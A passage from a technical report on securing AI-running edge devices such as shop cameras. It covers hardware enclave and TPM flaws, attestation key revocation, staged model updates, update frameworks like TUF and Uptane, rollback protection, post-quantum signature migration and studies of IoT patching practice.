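Some larger edge systems do use the affected technology. AMD sells embedded versions of its EPYC server processors, which a manufacturer might put in a factory gateway or an on-site server. Owners of these systems may wait longer for fixes. For an earlier flaw, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* gives the fix's release date as 2 December 2025 for the ordinary EPYC 7003 series and 2 January 2026 for the embedded version.

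The assumption that physical attacks are rare does not hold for edge devices, because the device's owner may be the attacker whom vendors exclude from their threat models.

But edge hardware is not necessarily weaker against physical attack. Chuang and colleagues point out that an older version of SGX for personal computers used stronger memory encryption than the server version, but could protect only 512 MB. Intel used weaker encryption in the server version so that it could protect up to a terabyte. A small device that needs to protect one key and a short program could, in principle, use the stronger encryption.

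An operator also cannot conclude much from the absence of a published attack on a particular camera chip, because researchers tend to study widely used processors and nobody may have looked at that chip. The fall in equipment costs from 170,000 dollars to under 1,000 suggests an operator should not rely on expense to deter a determined owner.

### Flaws in device hardware

#### Security chips in PCs and gateways

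The device-side flaws that most directly affect remote attestation concern the TPM, which holds a machine's start-up measurements. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, describes two flaws in *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026). Both are in code that many manufacturers base their own TPMs on.

Researchers at Intel found two flaws that undermine the guarantee that a certified attestation key belongs to a genuine TPM. An attacker with administrator-level access to a machine could obtain a certificate for a false key and use it to sign false measurements. The attack runs in software, so it doesn't require opening the device, and no equipment cost is reported. The Trusted Computing Group, the standards body behind the TPM, says in *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026) that one of the flaws affects every revision of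 the reference code up to the 2025 version.

AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* lists fixes for both PC and embedded processors. AMD sent most of them to device makers between May and July 2026, before the public disclosure on 11 August, but a few for recent Ryzen AI processors followed later that month. Device owners may have received the fixes much later.

The status of other products was less clear. On 12 August, CERT/CC listed two of 37 companies and organisations as affected, four as unaffected and 31 as unknown. The unknowns included Infineon, which makes the inexpensive chip that Hsu and colleagues priced in their study of large fleets. A camera maker using such a chip would have had to ask its supplier whether the chip was vulnerable.

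#### A protected part of Windows

The Windows flaw allowed an attacker to run code inside a VBS enclave, an area of memory that should stay sealed even if the attacker controls the rest of Windows. The enclave belongs to a feature that warns people when they type their Windows password into an unsafe place. The Hacker News' *Four-Byte Write and Timing Bug Let Researchers Run Code* (2026) reports that the security firm Doyensec demonstrated the attack in a laboratory. The demonstration did not show that an attacker could read anyone's password.

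An attacker must already be able to run a program on the computer to use the flaw, so it can't be used to break in from the internet. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity of 7.8 out of 10, and said it had also found the problem on its own. On 8 September 2026 it released a fix for the two affected versions of Windows 11, and it knew of no real attacks.

The update also stops Windows from loading the old, vulnerable enclave, which an attacker could otherwise bring back because it still has a valid Microsoft signature. Windows has no general list for blocking vulnerable enclaves, so a similar flaw in another enclave might need its own rule. Before shipping the first version of an enclave that holds a model's key, an operator should ask how it would later withdraw that version.

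#### Phones

Phone TEEs have failed too. In *Trust Dies in Darkness* (2022), Shakevsky, Ronen and Wool of Tel Aviv University extracted keys that apps had stored in the protected hardware of Samsung Galaxy phones from the S8 to the S21. The attacker needed control of Android but did not have to open the phone. Samsung released fixes in August and October 2021. The October fix was necessary because an attacker could make newer phones fall back on the older, weaker way of protecting keys.

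People have also used leaked attestation keys, which have circulated online, to pass off modified phones as intact. Google publishes a list of revoked keys, and developers who verify Android's evidence directly have to check that list.

Revocation was awkward under Android's original arrangement because many phones shared an attestation key. Google's rules suggested sharing each key among at least 100,000 phones so that apps could not use it to track one person, but revoking a leaked key could then make genuine phones fail attestation. Google has since moved to remote provisioning, in which a phone obtains short-lived certificates over the internet, and has made it mandatory for phones that launch with Android 13 or later. Older phones remain in use, so an operator with a mixed fleet may have to deal with both.

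### One broken device or many impostors

A flaw that exposes one camera is a local problem unless the camera holds something that can be used elsewhere, such as an attestation key. A thief who copies that key can sign evidence on any computer without touching another camera.

| What the attacker gains | Examples | How far one success reaches | What can contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets or control inside a protected area | Skyfall, Windows enclave flaw | The attacked machine and any secrets it holds | A patch, and fewer secrets on each machine |
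| False measurements signed by a genuine chip | DDRop on TDX, Mior | Software the attacker runs on that machine | A patch for Mior; physical control for DDRop |
| An attestation key that works elsewhere | TEE.fail, leaked phone keys | Any number of computers | Revocation, once someone discovers the theft |
| A secret that every machine shares | Secret's master key | The whole network | Replacing the secret on every machine |

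Revocation is least useful when a genuine chip reports false measurements. No key has leaked, so there is no stolen copy to look for. An operator that identifies the altered machine can refuse its key, but nothing in the evidence looks suspicious. In relay attacks on attested TLS, by contrast, the evidence is accurate but describes a different machine.

Revoking a stolen attestation key cuts off every device that shares it. Suppose a thief extracts the key from one of the 100,000 cameras in the invented fleet. If every camera uses the same key, revoking it also cuts off 99,999 genuine cameras, and the operator may hesitate for days. If each batch of 1,000 has its own key, revoking it cuts off 999 genuine cameras. If each camera has its own key, revoking it cuts off no genuine cameras, and the operator can act at once.

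Individual keys also make copies easier to notice. With one-hour leases, a camera that runs all day normally renews its lease 24 times. If ten machines use its key all day, the verifier receives about 240 renewals. A camera with a poor connection might renew more often than usual, so the operator should investigate a small excess before revoking the key. A thief who uses one copy and keeps the real camera switched off would produce no excess.

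Individual keys weaken privacy because an operator can track each device by its key. This is probably acceptable for a company's shop cameras but not for personal phones. Android's remote provisioning reduces this problem by giving different apps different keys.

### Responses that reduce the damage

#### Patch levels and revocation

When a vendor has fixed a flaw, the verifier should require evidence that the device has the fix. AMD lists the minimum security version that each processor must report once the routing flaw is fixed. For the EPYC 9005 series, the fix appeared on 26 November 2025 and the minimum is 5. If a verifier still accepts 4, an attacker has a reason to keep the old firmware.

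The TPM flaws need more care because they affect how a verifier learns that a key is genuine. The Trusted Computing Group recommends that organisations issuing certificates for TPM keys add a check that rejects the false keys, which works even before the device has new firmware. It also recommends confirming that the TPM's firmware includes the fix, and explains how to repeat the check on existing keys when deciding whether to revoke their certificates. An operator that only updates its devices could leave a false key's certificate valid.

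A higher minimum excludes genuine devices that have missed an update. In the camera fleet, the 3,000 cameras that are out of contact on the day the operator raises the minimum would fail their next check. They should then get access only to the update server.

#### Knowing where the hardware is

Checking patch levels does not protect against an attack that has no patch. According to Chuang and colleagues, some blockchain networks responded to TEE.fail by checking that a server is in a secure cloud data centre. A stricter policy accepts only individual processors known to be in safe places. Intel similarly suggests that platform owners identify the certificates of the machines they control, which lets a customer link evidence to a physical location.

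These measures suit a hospital's locked server room better than a shop. A camera maker can match each key to its inventory, but this proves only that the key once belonged to a camera sent to that shop, not that the camera is still on the wall or that nobody has opened it. Seals and sensors that detect an open case can help if someone inspects the seals and the sensor can erase the keys before an attacker reaches them.

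Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reports that AMD is building a defence against physical attacks into the back of the silicon. Such features make attacks harder, but they don't protect cameras already in shops, and a buyer should still ask which attacks the maker has tested and whether its security promise now covers them.

#### Decisions that do not depend on one signature

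France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, advises users facing the strongest attackers to avoid shared infrastructure run by providers they cannot trust. It prefers that they use dedicated hardware, with confidential computing as an extra safeguard. It also recommends decrypting sensitive data only after attestation succeeds, but warns that the technology is very difficult to use securely. Under this advice, attestation cannot make an untrustworthy host safe.

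An edge operator can apply the same principle by limiting what a device may do after it passes a check. A camera that counts customers needs permission only to upload a number. If an impostor obtains that permission, it can send false counts for one shop, which staff can notice by looking at the queue. Attestation with current patches also protects well against someone who has altered the software without breaking the hardware.

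Face matching justifies stricter conditions, such as a current patch level, an individual key that matches the inventory, and a connection from the expected shop. The operator could also send each camera only its own shop's watch list instead of the whole chain's. A shop owner who defeats the hardware would still obtain that list, but the owner may already be entitled to see it. A thief with the camera's key would get the faces from one shop, and the operator could revoke that camera without disabling any other.

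## Delivering updates and making sure they take effect

Requiring a newer version protects a fleet only if the devices can get that version and then run it. Suppose the camera maker's current model, release 41, often misses people in wheelchairs. The maker retrains the model and wants to install the new version, release 42, on all 100,000 cameras.

### One update from start to finish

1. The maker compresses the retrained model for the camera's chip, tests the compressed file, and writes and signs a manifest. The manifest lists the file's hash and size, the release number, the cameras it suits and the firmware it needs.
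2. The update server offers release 42 to 100 cameras.
3. Each camera checks the signature and confirms that the release is newer than its own and suits its hardware. It then downloads the model and compares the hash.
4. The camera stores release 42 beside release 41, which keeps running.
5. The camera restarts with release 42 on trial. If the model crashes or miscounts the people in a few stored test images, the camera goes back to release 41.
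6. The camera sends fresh attestation evidence that includes the hash of the running model, and the verifier records the update as complete.
7. The server offers the release to more cameras.
8. When the maker no longer needs the way back, each camera raises a counter in protected storage and refuses any release below it.

Raising the counter before the trial could leave a camera with a new release that doesn't work and an old one that it refuses to run. If the trial required a reply from the server, an attacker who blocked the connection could force every camera back to release 41. But if the trial didn't check networking at all, a release that broke it could pass, and the camera could never receive a correction. A reasonable compromise is to test that the network hardware and the update program start properly, without requiring the server to reply.

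A camera may download release 42 but run release 41 until someone restarts it, so the maker should count a camera as updated only when its evidence shows the new hash. Microsoft recommends that updates enter through a trusted build environment, so that a change made on site shows up as a deviation from the approved measurements and doesn't become the new standard.

Some manufacturers have left out even the signature check. *Towards Characterizing IoT Software Update Practices* (Bradley and Barrera, 2022) examined recorded traffic from 55 consumer devices and found no protection against tampering when a D-Link movement sensor, an Amcrest camera and a Wemo device fetched firmware. The Apple TV also downloaded firmware over an unencrypted connection, but checked it using digital signatures. The researchers could read only unencrypted traffic, so they could not determine how common the fault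 was.

### How a model differs from firmware

Models are large. Suppose the camera's model takes up 2 GB and its firmware 50 MB. On a connection of 10 megabits a second, the firmware takes 40 seconds to download and the model about 27 minutes. Updating the whole fleet means sending 5 terabytes of firmware or 200 terabytes of models. A camera that keeps the old model during the trial needs 4 GB of storage for both models.

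Carmakers can reduce the load with delta updates, which contain only the code or data that has changed. These work less well for a retrained model because training can change nearly every parameter. Carmakers could instead send an adapter, a small file of adjustments to a model that otherwise stays the same. The manifest and the attestation evidence would then have to cover the adapter too.

Testing is also harder, because a new release can make fewer mistakes overall and still fail on inputs that the old one handled correctly. Suppose release 41 gets 5 per cent of test images wrong and release 42 gets 4 per cent wrong. The new release may have fixed 3 per cent of the images and broken 2 per cent. If real requests resemble the test images, a camera that handles 200 requests a day will make about four mistakes a day on requests that the old model got right. A shop manager may notice these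 mistakes and conclude that the update made the camera worse.

The side effects of an update are also hard to predict. A model updated to recognise wheelchairs might start counting shopping trolleys as customers, and the maker couldn't find the reason by reading the code. The maker therefore needs to check that each new model does no worse than the old one on a fixed set of old cases, with separate results for dim shops, crowded shops and each type of camera. It should run these tests with the compressed file on the actual chip, since compression can change the answers.

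Some cameras could also run the new model alongside the old one on live images, without acting on the new model's answers. Comparing the answers would show where the models disagree, though a person would still have to decide which is right. These cameras would need enough memory and processing power for both models.

### How fast to widen a release

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to computers running Windows, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike released its main software in stages but had not done the same for these data files. An operator could easily make that mistake with a model, which is also a data file.

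A first stage of 100 cameras will reveal a fault that affects every camera, but it can miss one that appears only with an unusual lens or certain lighting. If the fault affects one camera in 1,000, a random group of 100 has a 9.5 per cent chance of including an affected camera. A group of 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance, and a group of 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance. The maker can improve these odds by choosing cameras of every type from a range of shops. Someone also has to notice the fault, and people are less likely to notice a wrong count than a crash.

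A slow release leaves devices exposed for longer when the update fixes a security flaw. If the maker widens the release to 1,000 cameras after two days, 10,000 after five and the whole fleet after nine, the last 90,000 cameras remain vulnerable for nine days. According to Uptane, an update standard for vehicles, attackers may compare two firmware images to work out which flaw the newer one fixes. Attackers can therefore use the first stage of a security update to learn how to attack the rest of the fleet. For an urgent fix, the maker might accept a higher risk of a faulty release and update every camera in a day. Changing only the vulnerable program and not the model would reduce that risk.

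### What the update frameworks are built to survive

With a single signing key, a thief who steals it can send any software to every device. The Update Framework (TUF), a general design that dates from 2009, limits the damage by dividing the work among four roles with separate keys:

- The root role states which keys the other roles may use. Its keys should stay offline.
- The targets role signs the hashes and sizes of approved files.
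- The snapshot role lists the current versions of the signed file lists. This prevents a mix-and-match attack, in which an attacker combines genuine files that never belonged together, such as a new model and old image-preparation code.
- The timestamp role regularly signs a short statement of what is current, so that a device can recognise an old answer.

Each role can also require several signatures, such as any three from five people. The timestamp key has to be online because an automatic process uses it, but a thief who steals only that key can't approve new software and can at most hide newer releases for a time. If attackers steal enough root keys, the TUF specification advises operators to assume that the attackers have already taken over the affected machines, and calls safe recovery nearly impossible.

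Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the regular re-signing by far the most controversial part of the design, because it addresses a narrow threat: a freeze attack, in which someone keeps telling a device that its old software is current. Remote attestation already shows the camera maker which cameras still run release 41, so re-signing adds less than it would for a program that never reports its version. It still helps the camera itself detect a freeze attack, though TUF leaves the response to the operator.

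Vehicles need a more complex update system because a car contains many small computers, and each car may need a different combination of updates. According to *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017), earlier systems made carmakers choose between tailoring updates to each car and staying secure if an attacker broke into the server. Uptane provides both by using two servers. The image repository holds all approved software and a list of that software signed with offline keys. The director selects the software for each car and signs its instructions with online keys.

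A computer in the car that performs full verification accepts software only if both servers' signed records agree. An attacker who controls the director can pick unsuitable updates from the approved list but can't add malicious software to it. Uptane assumes no attacker controls both servers. Weaker computers may check only the director's instructions, and they depend on a more capable one in the same car to do the full check.

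A device needs a reliable clock to check expiry dates. Uptane's *Best practices* warns that a computer without a secure source of time may fail to receive the latest updates. If its clock runs far ahead, valid records appear to have expired. Cars that stay offline for months can also miss a change of signing keys.

The IETF's SUIT group (Software Updates for Internet of Things) designed a manifest for devices too small to handle several layers of records. The manifest contains a sequence number, a hash of the software and the intended device type. The device can therefore reject an old release or one for different hardware after checking a single signed document. But if the device trusts only one signing key, anyone who steals that key can sign any software and the device will accept it. To guard against this, the operator would have to require more signatures or add a protected way to replace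 the key.

Bradley and Barrera conclude that manufacturers were not using the available update standards, and they name the two SUIT documents as a way to make the designs they found more consistent. But the traffic they examined dates from 2019 or earlier, and the IETF published those documents in 2021 and 2022, so their data can't show whether manufacturers have since adopted SUIT.

| Framework | Failure it is built to survive | Failure that remains |
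|---|---|---|
| TUF | Theft of one key, or of fewer keys than a role requires | Theft of enough root keys |
| Uptane | A break-in at either the director or the image repository | A break-in at both |
| SUIT | Altered, outdated or misdirected software | Theft of the signing key, unless the operator adds other protection |

Uptane explicitly excludes from its scope malware that enters a trusted package before signing, and TUF doesn't examine a file's contents. Detecting whether a model was tampered with before signing therefore depends on the build records and the behavioural tests.

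### A way back that attackers can't use

An operator wants to restore release 41 quickly if release 42 fails in the shops. An attacker may want to restore it because it has a known flaw. If a single number controls both, the operator has to choose between a way back and protection from attackers. A separate security level avoids this:

| Release | Change | Security level | Earlier release the camera may restore |
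|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | The current model | 7 | Any at level 7 |
| 42 | Better counting of wheelchair users | 7 | 41 |
| 43 | Fix for a flaw in the program that loads the model | 8 | None |
| 44 | The model from release 41 with the fix from release 43 | 8 | 43 |

The camera's counter stores the lowest security level the camera will accept. It stays at 7 while the maker tries out release 42 and rises to 8 after the camera has confirmed that release 43 works. If the model in release 43 then miscounts, the maker can't return the cameras to release 41, but it can put the older model into a new release that keeps the security fix. Android's start-up check similarly uses a rollback number that a manufacturer can leave unchanged between releases.

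Preparing release 44 in advance would save time in an emergency, though the maker would have to test the old model with the new program. The plan fails if the flaw is in the model itself, for example because someone poisoned it. The maker then needs an older model that it still trusts.

Apple instead requires online permission to install any version of iOS. Its server must sign the version for that particular iPhone, and Apple stops signing older versions. This gives Apple precise control over which older versions a phone can return to, but the method doesn't work on a device without a connection.

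An attacker can exploit the counter by raising a version number so far that genuine new releases look old, which TUF calls a fast-forward attack. On some chips the counter consists of tiny fuses that the device blows one at a time, so it can rise only a limited number of times. Raising it only for security fixes makes the fuses last longer.

### Automatic updates and the owner's approval

The Cyber Resilience Act will make automatic installation the default where suitable. Automatic installation updates devices whose owners would never update them themselves. Owner approval works better for some equipment, because a hospital can't let a scanner restart during an examination and a factory may have to test a new model with its own machinery first.

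Bundling security fixes with new models causes trouble under either system. An owner who distrusts the new model has to refuse the fix too. The camera maker could instead install security fixes automatically at night and let each shop delay a new model for a few weeks. The maker would then have to test its fixes with two or more models.

#### UN Regulation 156

The law on updates is more developed for vehicles than for shop cameras. The United Nations adopted Regulation 156 in 2020, and the European Union has required compliance for new types of car since July 2022 and for all new cars since July 2024. The United States is not a party to the agreement behind the regulation.

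The regulation covers both the manufacturer and the car. The manufacturer's update process needs a certificate, which lasts at most three years. Before each update, the manufacturer must identify the vehicles concerned, confirm that the software suits them, and record whether the update affects any system that needed official approval. For example, if it retrains the model that detects pedestrians for automatic braking, it has to assess the effect on braking before sending the model out, and may need the authority to extend its approval.

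For updates sent over the air, the regulation sets these conditions:

- The car must have enough power to finish the update.
- If installing the update could affect safety, the manufacturer must show how the car will do so safely. Where necessary, this means preventing anyone from driving the car during the installation.
- After a failed or interrupted update, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state.
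- The manufacturer must tell the user beforehand what the update is for, what it changes and how long it will take, and afterwards whether it succeeded.

These duties require the manufacturer to inform the user, but not to obtain consent. The regulation also sets no general deadline for updating every car, so a manufacturer can comply while some cars remain on an old version.

Approved systems may carry a software identification number that an inspector can read from the car. The number must change when new software leads to a new or extended approval, but not with every update, so two cars with the same number could run different models. The manufacturer must keep a register of the software versions covered by each number, with data for checking their integrity. An inspector could use this register to check a car's software more closely than the number alone allows. For a fleet operator,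 a hash of the model in fresh attestation evidence identifies the model more precisely than the number does.

Under Regulation 156, a carmaker decides and records whether an update changes an approved function before releasing it. This practice would be useful for other devices too. A maker of face-matching cameras, for example, could keep the same record, which would help it argue later about whether a new model was a substantial modification under the AI Act. The regulation doesn't specify which behavioural tests a retrained model must pass.

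### Making an update binding

Weeks after the last stage, some devices will still run release 41. The operator can add pressure to update by withdrawing the old reference value, so that these devices' leases no longer renew. It should do this only after every camera has had a chance to update, because cameras waiting for a later stage would otherwise lose access through no fault of their owners.

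The table shows how four measures would affect an honest shop whose camera loses its connection for 30 days.

| Measure | Effect on the offline camera | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 24-hour lease | Its credentials expire within a day; it can still count locally | Little effect on a device that needs no online service |
| Online services refuse old versions | None until it reconnects, when it must update first | The same |
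| Shutdown when support ends | None before that date, then it stops | The owner loses a working device; someone who controls the device may remove the rule |
| Shutdown after 14 days without an update check | It stops on day 14 | An attacker who blocks the connection can disable the camera |

Refusing online services is the mildest of these measures, and it is probably enough for a camera that only uploads counts. A shutdown works without a connection, which also makes it dangerous. In December 2016 Samsung prepared an update that stopped its fire-prone Galaxy Note 7 phones from charging. The American network Verizon at first refused to distribute it because some customers might have no other phone in an emergency.

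An operator should therefore hesitate to shut down anything that people rely on for safety. Microsoft points out that disconnected devices can't depend on live policy updates, so the operator has to settle the rules before the connection drops. A clinic with a poor connection might get a longer lease and receive its updates on a USB drive, as Uptane allows for cars.

### Signature schemes that age

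All these methods assume that nobody can forge a signature. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which are designed to withstand quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum schemes by the first half of 2027.

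Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of national security systems to speed up the same change. The agency warned that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, and told operators to plan to replace hardware where necessary (gHale, 2026, *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

Specialists disagree about what the NSA's advice reveals. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, including those used in the common P-256 and Ed25519 signature schemes, are probably broken or much weaker than thought. The NSA asks operators to look for these schemes but doesn't single out RSA or the larger curve P-384. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) is less confident, because earlier NSA guidance already preferred P-384 and RSA with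 keys of at least 3,072 bits. In *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?*, Petersson (2026) adds that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256 is broken. This evidence is second-hand, but an operator choosing hardware that will last ten years should treat P-256 as suspect.

A broken signature scheme is worse than a stolen key. Every camera contains the public key it uses to check updates. If an attacker can calculate the private key from that public key, keeping the private key offline doesn't help. Requiring three signatures from five people doesn't help either if all five use the same scheme, and an attacker could forge the records of both Uptane servers. TUF's specification documents three signature schemes, including Ed25519 and P-256, and lets operators use others.

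Whether a device can move to a new scheme depends on where it checks the signature.

| Where the check is | Can it change? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An app or the operating system | Yes, through an ordinary update | An app that checks model files |
| A replaceable bootloader | Often, if the device has enough memory and the code beneath it allows the change | wolfBoot, which supports three post-quantum schemes |
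| A separate security chip | Only if its maker designed for it | Infineon's SLB 9672, which checks an extra signature on its own firmware |
| Permanent code in a chip | No; the owner has to replace the hardware | The YubiKey 5 login key, whose firmware nobody can update |

The wolfBoot entry relies on the vendor's own description (Ishikiriyama, 2026, *The NSA Urges Faster PQC Migration*). One device may also contain several separate checks. *When a server patch means buying a new board* (2026) gives the example of an HPE server whose management chip supports quantum-resistant signatures for the server's firmware. The buyer would need to ask separately whether the storage controller in the same server can check such signatures on its own updates.

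If a camera's chip is fixed to an old signature scheme, its update program can still be changed to require a post-quantum signature, which stops a network attacker from sending it a forged release. Someone who already controls the operating system, or has opened the camera, might still replace the bootloader with one that carries a forged signature in the old scheme. That risk may be acceptable for cameras that count customers, but it is a good reason to replace face-matching cameras sooner.

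The maker has to finish switching signature schemes before attackers can forge the old signatures. The last update signed under the old scheme would install the new check and remove the old key. As Valsorda points out, authentication is secure only when no vulnerable trust anchor remains, so a camera that accepts either kind of signature is as weak as the older scheme. Requiring both signatures protects the camera as long as at least one scheme remains unbroken.

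The 3,000 cameras out of contact would miss that last update. When they return, they would still trust the old scheme, and an attacker might reach them before the maker does. The maker may have to update them by hand or replace them. Using attestation to confirm updates is also affected, because P-256 is common in TPMs and in the secure chips of phones, as Petersson notes. An attacker who could calculate a camera's attestation key could falsely report that the camera had installed an update, even though each camera had its own key.

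Suppliers may not be ready for post-quantum signatures. In *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*, Ivezic (2026) writes that MITRE, an American research organisation, found that products already offered post-quantum key exchange, which protects connections, but that signatures lagged behind. The new signatures are also larger. One made with ML-DSA-87, a scheme the NSA approves, takes up 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256. The difference is trivial beside a 2 GB model but can matter on a microcontroller with a few tens of kilobytes of protected memory.

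Post-quantum signature schemes can also turn out to be weak. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though no production system was affected. A buyer should therefore ask which signature scheme a chip supports today and whether the chip can change schemes a second time.

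## What the patching record of connected devices shows

Even a well-designed update system protects a camera only if the maker has a fix, the fix covers that camera, and the owner allows the update. Researchers have measured how often these steps fail for routers, cameras and hospital equipment. AI devices have little update history, so these measurements are the best guide to what an operator should expect.

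### Flaws the maker never fixes

When a researcher reports a flaw in one router, the maker should check its other products for the same flaw. Tay, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Disclosure is a Two-Way Street*, tested how often makers overlook some of the affected products. They could not afford hundreds of devices, so they ran the devices' firmware in an emulator, a program that imitates the hardware. Of 9,156 firmware images from eight brands, 3,569 worked well enough to test, covering 566 models of router and camera. They tried 54 exploits, programs that demonstrate known flaws, on each working image.

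At least one exploit worked on 312 of the 566 models. There were 467 combinations of a model and a working exploit, counting each once regardless of how many firmware versions it affected. In 422 of them, nobody had publicly listed that model as having that flaw. On 181 models, an unlisted exploit worked even against the latest firmware. Using a search engine for internet-connected devices, Tay and colleagues estimated that 1.04 million devices of these 181 models were online, give or take about 200,000.

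A Netgear flaw from 2017 shows how vulnerable device models can go unpatched. By the best estimate, it affected 15 models. The researcher who found it reported four, and Netgear accepted one of those, dismissed the other three, and found six more itself. It then fixed one model and declined to fix the six because it no longer supported them. The remaining five of the 15 appeared in no report or notice. D-Link announced a corrected firmware version for one of its cameras, but Tay and colleagues could not find that version anywhere, and the exploit still worked on the newest firmware D-Link offered.

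The end of support explains many of these failures. Of the 53 combinations that makers had acknowledged but not fixed, 39 involved devices that were no longer supported. But 139 of the vulnerable models were still supported when the exploit became public, and 109 of those have received neither a notice nor a fix since.

The study doesn't show what share of all connected devices is vulnerable, because it covers only eight brands and only flaws for which someone had published a working exploit or enough detail to write one. Emulation also produces false alarms. Tay and colleagues checked 60 of the 422 unlisted combinations by hand and confirmed 47, which is 78 per cent (the paper gives 81.7). At that rate, about 330 of the 422 would be real. Nine of the 13 false alarms were crashes caused by a flaw other than the one under test. The search engine also misses most devices behind a home router,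 which lowers the count of vulnerable devices.

A vulnerable device may never be attacked. Al Alsadi (2025) notes in *From Disclosure to Exploitation* that attackers use only a small fraction of the flaws disclosed in connected devices. The million devices are best understood as ones that a stranger could attack with a published tool. The more useful lesson for a camera maker is that when it fixes one model, it should test every other model that shares the code.

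Some makers never hear of a flaw because they offer no way to report one. Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026) examined the websites of 491 makers of consumer devices in 2025 for *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT*, a survey for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body. They found that 199 makers, or 40.5 per cent, had a reporting channel, up from 35.6 per cent a year earlier and 9.7 per cent in 2018. Only 136 of the 491 also told researchers when to expect a reply or a fix. Among companies whose main products are for security, 33 per cent had a channel.

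Makers of popular products were much more likely to have a channel. At three large British retailers, every maker in the sample of best-selling products had one, though at Amazon's British site only nine of 15 did. The survey counts each maker once, whatever its sales, so the 59.5 per cent without a channel probably sell far less than 59.5 per cent of devices. For a camera sold to shops, the better comparison is a separate group of 48 makers that sell to businesses, of which 44 offered a channel.

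A reporting channel may be just a web page, and Panesar and colleagues did not test whether anyone answers the reports. Most large router makers have reporting procedures, but these did not prevent the failures that Tay and colleagues found. An operator buying cameras should treat the lack of a channel as a reason to reject a supplier, but should ask to see past fixes before trusting a supplier that has one.

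### New firmware with old parts

A device maker can release new firmware regularly and still leave old flaws in it. Most firmware is built partly from libraries, ready-made pieces of code that many products share. Someone has to notice that a library has a newer version and include it in the next release.

*Software Update Practices on Smart Home IoT Devices* (Prakash, Xie and Huang, 2022) examined network traffic that volunteers had recorded in 4,562 homes between April 2019 and October 2021. Some programs send their name and version when they make an unencrypted connection. The researchers tracked four such programs across 23,837 devices, of which 359 appeared to be smart-home devices and many of the rest were computers and phones. None of the 359 sent the version number of the latest release available at the time.

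Prakash and colleagues could not tell whether the makers had been slow to send updates or the owners slow to install them. They did see makers move devices to a newer version that was already out of date, which no owner could have prevented. The sample is small, includes only devices that made unencrypted connections, and is skewed by 105 Samsung SmartThings units that all used the same version.

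Firmware images show which software versions makers ship, whether or not owners install updates. In *AutoFirm*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) downloaded 6,901 firmware images from 21 makers and read the version numbers of 349 libraries inside them. In 67.3 per cent of cases the maker had kept an outdated library. One old version of a networking tool appeared in 488 images.

Chen and colleagues' figures for delay are less reliable. They report that makers took 1.34 years on average to replace a vulnerable library, but also that 80 per cent of libraries took more than two years to update. These figures can't both describe the same libraries, because the second implies an average of at least 1.6 years. The method also relies on version numbers, so it would count an old library as vulnerable even if the maker had repaired it without changing its number.

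Newer work avoids that problem by running exploits instead of reading version numbers, and it reaches a similar conclusion. Tay and colleagues found that two Asus routers shared a flaw reported only for the older one. In the program containing the flaw, 60 per cent of the functions were almost identical on both devices. Asus was still updating the newer router in December 2024, months after the flaw became public, but the flaw remained. Of 41 exploits that worked on unsupported devices, 13 also worked on supported ones. A maker that ignores reports about its old products may therefore be leaving the same flaws in its current ones.

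### Fixes that nobody installs

Hospitals have strong reasons to keep their equipment secure, and they employ technicians to look after it, so their record shows what happens when neglect is not the main problem. For *Patching Up*, Kustosch, Gañán and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people at nine healthcare organisations in the Netherlands, Italy and the United Kingdom, and a security specialist at each of three device makers. Kustosch's doctoral thesis, *Security by Expectation* (2026), includes the study and gives details of 25 updates that the hospital staff described.

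All 25 required someone to go to the device, usually with a USB stick or a laptop. The devices got an update about once a year on average, but the interval ranged from two months to several years. One organisation needed six months to update 200 ECG heart monitors. Remote updating was often available, but the hospitals rarely used it.

They gave sensible reasons for this. A laptop that was part of a medical device had once started updating itself during an operation. Another time, a staff member accepted an update on a device's screen without knowing it would take hours, and patients lost half a day of appointments. Technicians wanted to choose when to install updates themselves, which often meant waiting for a patient to leave the bed.

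Even finding out about updates took a lot of work. One hospital had about 400 suppliers, many with their own website for announcements, and none of the nine organisations kept track of every available update. Portable equipment such as infusion pumps was hard to locate, and some technicians wished they could attach tracking tags. Two participants said one update on one device cost around 10,000 euros, although urgent fixes for patient safety were free. Four of the 25 updates caused problems and had to be reversed.

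Device makers have to show that each change leaves the device safe for patients, and they may have to send thousands of technicians around the world to install it. To do this less often, they bundle security fixes with new features. The hospital then finds it harder to decide whether to install an update, because it must check whether the device will behave differently. Several hospital staff told Kustosch that they would simply install an update that contained only security fixes.

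Many hospitals instead put medical devices on separate parts of the network. This is a reasonable precaution, but one compromised device can still attack the others on the same part. The sample is small, and because Kustosch found participants through professional contacts, these hospitals may be more careful than most. The cases also rely on participants' memories. They are good evidence of why updates are not installed, but not of how often this happens across hospitals.

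Owners may not be able to tell whether a device in their home is up to date. In *Am I Just Dumb?*, van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people in the Netherlands to follow official advice and each check for updates on three of six best-selling devices, which included an indoor camera. All six devices had a way to update, and the researchers had already connected them and paired them with their apps. Participants still established the state of the firmware in fewer than half of the 84 attempts, and many blamed themselves. The study took place in a laboratory with a ten-minute target, so results at home may differ, but people at home have less reason to persist.

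### Support that ends or was never promised

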